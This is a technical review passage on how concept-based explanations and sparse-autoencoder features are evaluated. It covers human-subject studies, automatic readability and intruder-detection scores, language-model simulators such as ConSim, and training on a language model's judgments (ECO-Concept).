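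Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with a no-support group. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers expected the emails to be familiar but their concepts open to interpretation, and the sparrows to be unfamiliar but their concepts easy to see. Each model used six concepts. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the model got eight of the ten right. The table shows how often people were correct.

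| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group in each study, but not significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the prediction itself. Without the unaided group, the results could have suggested that the support made no difference. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, only 3 percentage points below the best groups.

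Concepts should be most valuable when the model is wrong, because they give people a chance to notice the mistake. For emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction ($p=0.047$). This benefit did not recur with sparrows, where the published averages imply that people who saw fixed concepts were right on roughly 50% of the birds the model misclassified, compared with roughly 69% for people without support. That difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign in it that the concepts protected people from the model's errors.

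The main evidence for letting users change the concepts comes from the sparrow study. People changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they mostly used the feature as intended. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the prediction ($p=0.049$).

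This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who changed concepts may have been more careful, and the researchers did not remove less careful people from the other group. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails. But care may matter more for sparrows, where a close look at the chest shows whether it has stripes, than for emails, where people can disagree about what counts as time pressure. A fairer test would require one randomly chosen group to check every concept before answering and compare everyone in it with everyone in the prediction-only group.

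## Language models and formulas in place of human raters

Studies with people can cover only a small number of concepts, but sparse autoencoders can find millions of features in a language model. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave raters up to five minutes per concept. At five minutes each, a million features would take one person about 83,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work.

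Researchers have therefore tried replacing human raters with formulas and language models. These substitutes are useful only if they agree with people, and earlier automatic measures often did not. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared such measures with experiments on people and found that the measures did not reflect what makes a model interpretable to humans.

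### Scoring a concept by its most active words

Li and colleagues wanted to measure readability, or how easily people can understand a concept. Their method runs a language model over a large collection of text and finds the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate a concept most. It also removes the surrounding words one at a time to see which ones the activation depends on. The ten strongest tokens represent the concept, and the readability score is higher when they are more similar to each other.

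The researchers compared four formulas for the similarity of two tokens, $x_i$ and $x_j$. One of them, UCI, is

$$\mu_{\text{UCI}}=\log\frac{P(x_i,x_j)+\epsilon}{P(x_i)P(x_j)}.$$

UCI is high when the tokens occur together more often than chance would predict. The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. EmbCos is the cosine similarity of the vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens, the same calculation that ICE's developers applied to people's descriptions. The other two formulas are UMass, a variant of UCI, and EmbDist, which uses the distance between the vectors.

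One autoencoder feature was active for "north", "west", "eastern" and similar words. EmbCos ranked it first among 200 concepts, but UCI ranked it 172nd because a short passage usually mentions only one direction.

Li and colleagues first checked whether each measure was reliable. They calculated it twice on the same concepts, and also compared its scores across ten batches of text using Cronbach's alpha:

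$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{all}}-\sum_j\sigma^2_j}{\sigma^2_{\text{all}}}.$$

Here $J$ is the number of batches, $\sigma^2_j$ is the variance of the concepts' scores in batch $j$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of their summed scores. The researchers required an alpha of at least 0.9. With ten batches of equal variance, an average correlation of 0.47 between batches is enough. So a measure that passes is dependable over all ten batches, but its score from a single batch may still be noisy.

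UCI and UMass failed this check, and a widely used score based on language models failed the repetition test. For this score, a language model first describes a feature from examples. A language model then uses the description to guess how active the feature is in other text, and the score measures how well the guesses match the real activations.

To check the validity of the automatic scores, three people rated the readability of 200 concepts from a small language model, Pythia-70M, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the concepts were single neurons and half were autoencoder features. The raters gave separate scores for the tokens that activate a concept (input) and the tokens that the concept makes the model more likely to produce (output). The table shows how well three of the automatic scores agreed with the raters' scores, measured by Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of concepts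 that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Automatic score | Agreement with input ratings | Agreement with output ratings |
|---|---|---|
| EmbCos on input tokens | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| EmbCos on output tokens | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Language-model score | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues recommend EmbCos as an inexpensive substitute for human raters, since the language-model score cost them about a dollar per concept. The two scores matched human input ratings about equally well. Two human raters agreed with each other more closely, with an average $\tau$ of 0.77 for input. Ignoring ties, two people put about 88% of pairs in the same order, while EmbCos matched the human order for 78%. EmbCos is accurate enough to filter a large set of concepts, but not to judge whether a particular one is readable.

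The raters' task was also closer to coherency than to meaningfulness. Under their guidelines, they had to give high scores to tokens that shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form, but they did not have to name a concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out meaningfulness. The formula also does not check whether concepts differ from each other.

Readable concepts did not necessarily have much effect on the model's output. In the main experiment, correlations between the measures of readability and the measures of this effect were between 0 and 0.3.

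### Language models as intruder detectors

The intruder test, which came from research on topic models, can show whether a feature's examples belong together without anyone describing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave it to people and language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each question contained five short passages, four of which activated the feature being tested. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not that one. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting would not reveal which passage was the intruder.

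Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the human version themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 features. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Researchers who work on autoencoders may notice patterns that other readers miss.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with human accuracy at 0.84. The model usually did worse than the humans, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns people couldn't see. The choice of language model matters, however. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders, and its accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.64.

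Paulo and Belrose also tried comparing vectors for whole passages, which takes less compute. The correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48, perhaps because such a vector contains little information about the particular word that activates the feature. EmbCos avoids this problem by comparing the activating words directly.

Examples that activate a feature weakly can be less alike than those that activate it strongly. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into ten groups by strength and took all four genuine examples in a question from the same group. People found the intruder 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest groups. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest group than the strongest, but still well above chance.

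In another version, all five passages activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. If features were either on or off, accuracy should have been about 20%. Llama 3.1 70B identified one weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, but one strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time. It may have treated the strong example as the most typical and chosen one of the others. Explanations usually show only the strongest examples, so they can make a feature look more uniform than it is.

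### What the scores may be measuring instead

A language model can also do well at intruder detection by using a simple cue. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the task to a network that predicts protein structure. Their language model found the intruder 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found it 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the language model's test, 16 also passed the rule's. A feature can reasonably represent an amino acid, but these results give little evidence that the language model detected any larger biological pattern. Jedryszek and Crook suggest using intruders with the same amino acids as the genuine examples.

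Technical settings can matter even more. When they let the language model write up to 512 tokens instead of 16 before answering, its accuracy on features known to represent single amino acids rose from 17% to 97%.

Scores based on written descriptions can also depend heavily on which examples a researcher happens to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

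$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

They tested the description-and-guessing score on features from two language models. When they redrew the examples from the same text collection, the estimated ICC was slightly below zero for both models. The scores therefore gave essentially no consistent information about which features were easier to interpret. Average scores changed much less, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

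This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the same kind of score agreed fairly well with human judgments. The results may differ because Li and colleagues mixed neurons with autoencoder features, which were more readable on average. A noisy score can detect a large difference between two groups even if it cannot rank the features within one of them.

Features can also score highly when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models.

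More recent comparisons with people are encouraging but small. *From Input to Output* (2026) found correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 between its automatic scores and the ratings of two people on 40 features. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language model's task on 30 features. The model matched 97.3% of their individual predictions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. Agreement on individual examples can therefore overstate agreement about which features are interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model was better than people at describing image features and predicting their activations, so such a model may rate a feature as readable when people cannot understand it.

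### ConSim: predicting a model from its explanations

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models to test whole explanations, adapting the forward simulation test used with people. A language model reads a description of a classification task, an explanation of the classifier's concepts and, in most versions, some examples with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output for new texts without seeing explanations for those texts.

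This tests the concepts, their importance scores and their labels together. It comes closest to testing the "understandable" part of explicitness, with a language model as the reader. It does not test whether an explanation is immediate, because nobody measures how long a person would need to read it.

Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the reader and ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings for about $7. They ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. "Raw activations" in the table means that every unit counted as a concept.

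| Dataset | Factorisation | Sparse autoencoder | ICA | Raw activations | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Emotions in tweets | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

(Factorisation here is the non-negative kind used by ICE. ICA is independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. SVD is singular value decomposition.)

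Factorisation came first on every dataset, and PCA and SVD were always near the bottom. The middle of the ranking was less stable. On IMDB, giving no explanation beat every method except factorisation. Two versions of Gemini produced nearly the same overall order as GPT-4o-mini on a smaller set of experiments. But similar language models may share the same biases, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof people would produce the same ranking.

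Poché later led a follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which reproduced the broad order but found two ways to score well without learning how the classifier works. When the classes had their real names, a language model could classify the texts itself. On several datasets it scored above 70% with no explanations or examples. As in the test used with people, the classifier got half of the items wrong, so always giving the correct class would score only 50%. To reach 70%, the language model had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because some texts mislead both.

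Explanations therefore had little effect. In one comparison, an autoencoder described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept for the class consisted of words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against SVD. The language model scored 71.2% with either method.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then helped much more. But an explanation can succeed here just by revealing which class each label stands for. The follow-up demonstrated this by using the class names themselves as concepts, so that "surgeon" explained Class_0. These names beat every real explanation method, although they contained no information about how the classifier reached its predictions.

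The follow-up recommends always including such a comparison, including more of the classifier's mistakes, and using tasks that the language model cannot easily solve alone. The language models it used had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

### ECO-Concept: training on a language model's judgment

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* trains a classifier, ECO-Concept, to have concepts that are comprehensible to a language model. The classifier learns 20 concepts, each of which assigns an attention score to every word in a text. It adds up each concept's scores and predicts the class from the weighted totals.

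In the first stage of training, one penalty encourages a concept's strongest examples to have similar activations, and another encourages different concepts to have different activations. These correspond to the two halves of coherency, but similarity is computed from the network's activations instead of judged by people.

In the second stage, GPT-4o summarises what the words that activate a concept have in common, or reports that it finds no relation. GPT-4o-mini then uses the summary to highlight related words in other texts. If $A_m$ is the attention that concept $m$ gives to the words of a text and $S_m$ is the language model's highlighting, the penalty is

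$$\mathcal{L}_{com}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m\,\overline{\lVert A_m-S_m\rVert^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts, the bar means an average over texts and $\beta_m$ is the concept's importance to the classifier. Suppose a concept gives three words attention of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the language model highlights the first two, the squared difference is $0.01+0.04+0.01=0.06$. If it highlights only the third, the difference is 2.26, and training changes the concept accordingly. When GPT-4o finds no relation, $S_m$ is zero everywhere, so training discourages the concept from being active at all.

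The researchers tested the result with people on seven text classification tasks. For each concept, people tried to find the intruder among four examples, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In a separate study, people predicted the classifier's output for beer reviews and news articles. The table compares ECO-Concept with three other methods. Its intruder column shows averages over the seven tasks, calculated from the published results.

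| Method | Found the intruder | Predicted the output, beer | Predicted the output, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | not tested | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ProtoTEx | 57.1% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 58.8% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 72.9% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 80.7% | 98.3% | 86.7% |

The intruder results are the stronger evidence. ECO-Concept came first in all seven tasks, although it sometimes beat the next-best method by only one or two answers out of about 60.

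The prediction results show much less. With 20 texts and three people per text, ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is one answer for beer and two for news. People also saw the explanation while they predicted, including how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could often read off the answer without understanding the concepts.

People also gave ECO-Concept the highest ratings for consistency, clarity, relevance and comprehensibility. But they saw each concept with a summary written by a language model, so they may partly have been rating the summary.

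### Can a measure also be a training target?

If researchers train a model to score well on a measure, a high score is no longer good evidence of the quality the measure was meant to represent. Suppose someone trained an autoencoder to maximise EmbCos. A feature for "north", "North" and "northern" would score very well, while a feature for things to sit on might score badly because "saddle" and "beanbag" appear in different contexts. Training would favour lists of near-synonyms over broader concepts that people understand just as well.

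Some of ECO-Concept's automatic tests have this problem. One measures the share of concepts with a clear meaning, using the same summary prompt as in training. Even so, ECO-Concept scored only 60% to 85%, depending on the task. Another measure, based on how words occur together, depends less on the training, and ECO-Concept did best on it in six of the seven tasks.

The tests on people are a better answer, because a concept that only a language model could understand should do badly in them. They show that ECO-Concept's finished concepts make sense to people, but not that the language model's feedback is the reason, because ECO-Concept also differs from the other methods in its architecture and its other penalties. The researchers trained a version without the comprehensibility penalty, but compared it with the full version only on automatic measures. Giving people the same intruder questions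 about both versions would show how much the feedback helped.

The researchers also asked people how much they agreed with the language models' summaries and highlighting, and average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5. People saw the summary before judging it and may have accepted any plausible one, so these ratings are weaker support than they seem. Asking people to describe the concepts first would be a fairer test.

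Training for comprehensible highlights could make an explanation easier to read without making it a better account of the prediction. ECO-Concept's attention to a word depends on a vector that also carries information about the rest of the text. The classifier might highlight "creamy" in a beer review but give it more attention when the review is favourable overall. People would find the concept clear and pass the intruder test, yet the prediction would depend partly on words that the explanation does not highlight. A researcher could detect this by changing the other words and checking whether the attention to "creamy" changes.
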